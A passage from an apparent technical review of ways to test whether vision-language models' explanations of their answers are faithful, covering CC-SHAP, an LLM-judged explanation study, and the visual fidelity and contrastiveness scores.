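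Their alternative, CC-SHAP, does not change the input's content. It uses Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the parts of the input, to estimate how much each word and image patch contributed to the answer. It then does the same for the explanation and compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

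In four VLMs from 2023 and 2024, text accounted for at least 85% of the contributions to answers. The image contributed more to the models' explanations than to their answers, so the explanations relied partly on evidence that had played a smaller role in the answers. On multiple-choice tasks, the three older models had negative scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones.

A high score would not prove that the explanation "because it is red" is faithful. The patches that cover a red sign contain information about its colour, shape and texture. If those patches drive both the answer and the explanation, the score is high even when the model used the shape to answer and then cited the colour.

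### "Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone"

Other studies score explanations without changing the image or tracing what influenced the answer. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images from a few labelled examples under five conditions:

1. The model gives only the label.
2. It adds a short written explanation.
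3. It lists the visible features that support the label, such as "red" and "four equal sides".
4. It lists features, writes if–then rules based on the labelled examples, and says which rule fits.
5. It writes the definitions and observations in description logic, a formal language that a program can check.

The images showed everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. GPT-5 mini then scored each explanation on nine criteria, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table shows average accuracy and the scores for four of the criteria.

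| Condition | Accuracy, % | Mentions the main visible features | Makes only claims the image supports | Distinguishes the class from the others | Is logically coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Written explanation | 93.6 | 3.62 | 4.46 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of features | 93.1 | 3.62 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| Features and rules | 92.3 | 3.70 | 4.77 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
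| Description logic | 90.1 | 2.31 | 4.40 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

The results from Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues show that a demanding format can lower a small model's accuracy, but they don't show that explaining generally does. The researchers conclude that explaining makes the task harder, yet most of the fall in accuracy comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% with labels only to 83.0% with description logic. The average accuracy of the other three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Scout, fell by only 0.8 percentage points, and Llama did slightly better with a written explanation than without one.

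The description-logic explanations rarely contained invented details but often left out the features that mattered. This is a reason to report the criteria separately, since a short, uninformative explanation can score well on avoiding false claims.

#### A model as the judge

A model acting as judge can score thousands of explanations, but its scores need checking, so three researchers also rated 192 cases. The judge's scores had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the researchers' average ratings on six of the nine criteria, which is moderate to good agreement. Agreement was weaker on the other three.

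Of the criteria, how well an explanation distinguished the class from the alternatives correlated most consistently with a correct label, at 0.21 to 0.35. This may show that models answer correctly when they find the right features. But the judge saw both the image and the predicted label, so it could also have scored explanations lower because the label was wrong. Hiding the predicted label from the judge would help separate these two possibilities.

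None of the nine criteria tests faithfulness. If a model identifies a flower from its background and then accurately describes the petals, the judge cannot tell that the identification was not based on the petals.

### Visual fidelity and contrastiveness

Some users, such as blind people, have to decide whether to trust a model's answer without seeing the picture. *Believing without Seeing* proposes two scores for the model's explanation of its answer.

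Visual fidelity measures how accurately the explanation describes the image. GPT-4o turns each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the sign red?", and answers it from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. A program hides any mention of the answers in the explanation E. A language model then estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each option:

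contrastiveness = P(E implies the chosen answer) / sum of P(E implies each option)

Suppose the options are "square" and "circle" and the model chose "square". The statement "The object is red" might imply each option with probability 0.3, which gives a score of 0.5. The statement "It has four corners" might imply "square" with probability 0.9 and "circle" with probability 0.1, which gives a score of 0.9. Both statements could be true of the picture, but only the second helps to identify the shape.

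The researchers tested the scores on three VLMs and three sets of questions. On average, the product of the two scores was 0.16 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.10 for the best of three older measures that don't use the image. But on questions from blind users, the product was lower for GPT-4o's correct answers than for its wrong ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to an answer key that counted valid answers as wrong.

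People also judged whether a VLM's answer was right without seeing the image. On one question set, showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points.

These measures don't test whether the stated reason produced the answer. Visual fidelity measures whether an explanation matches the image, but a faithful explanation must match how the model reached its answer. A model that answers "red" from a learned association with strawberries, then correctly describes a red strawberry, gets the full visual fidelity score. If it gave its actual reason, that strawberries are usually red, there would be no visual detail to check.

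### Which measures test faithfulness

The table separates the measures by what they can show.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Changing the cited feature and asking again | Faithfulness, if the edit changes nothing else |
| Correlation between answer shifts and mentions of an object | Faithfulness, but only about which objects matter |
| Comparing a stated colour rule with later answers | Faithfulness of the rule |
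| CC-SHAP | Whether the same inputs drive the answer and the explanation, which faithfulness requires but which does not prove it |
| Visual fidelity; the judge's score for claims the image supports | Accuracy about the image |
| Contrastiveness; the judge's score for distinguishing the class | Whether the explanation supports the answer over the alternatives |
| The judge's scores for coherence, conciseness and readability | Clarity |

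Even the measures of faithfulness do not show which encoding inside the model led to the answer. If a model calls an object a stop sign "because it is red", a tester could recolour the sign in the image, then steer the model with a concept vector that restores only the "red" component of the activations. If the answer changes after the edit and returns to "stop sign" after the steering, but random vectors of the same length do not restore it, the stated reason matches both a feature of the image and an encoding that the model uses.
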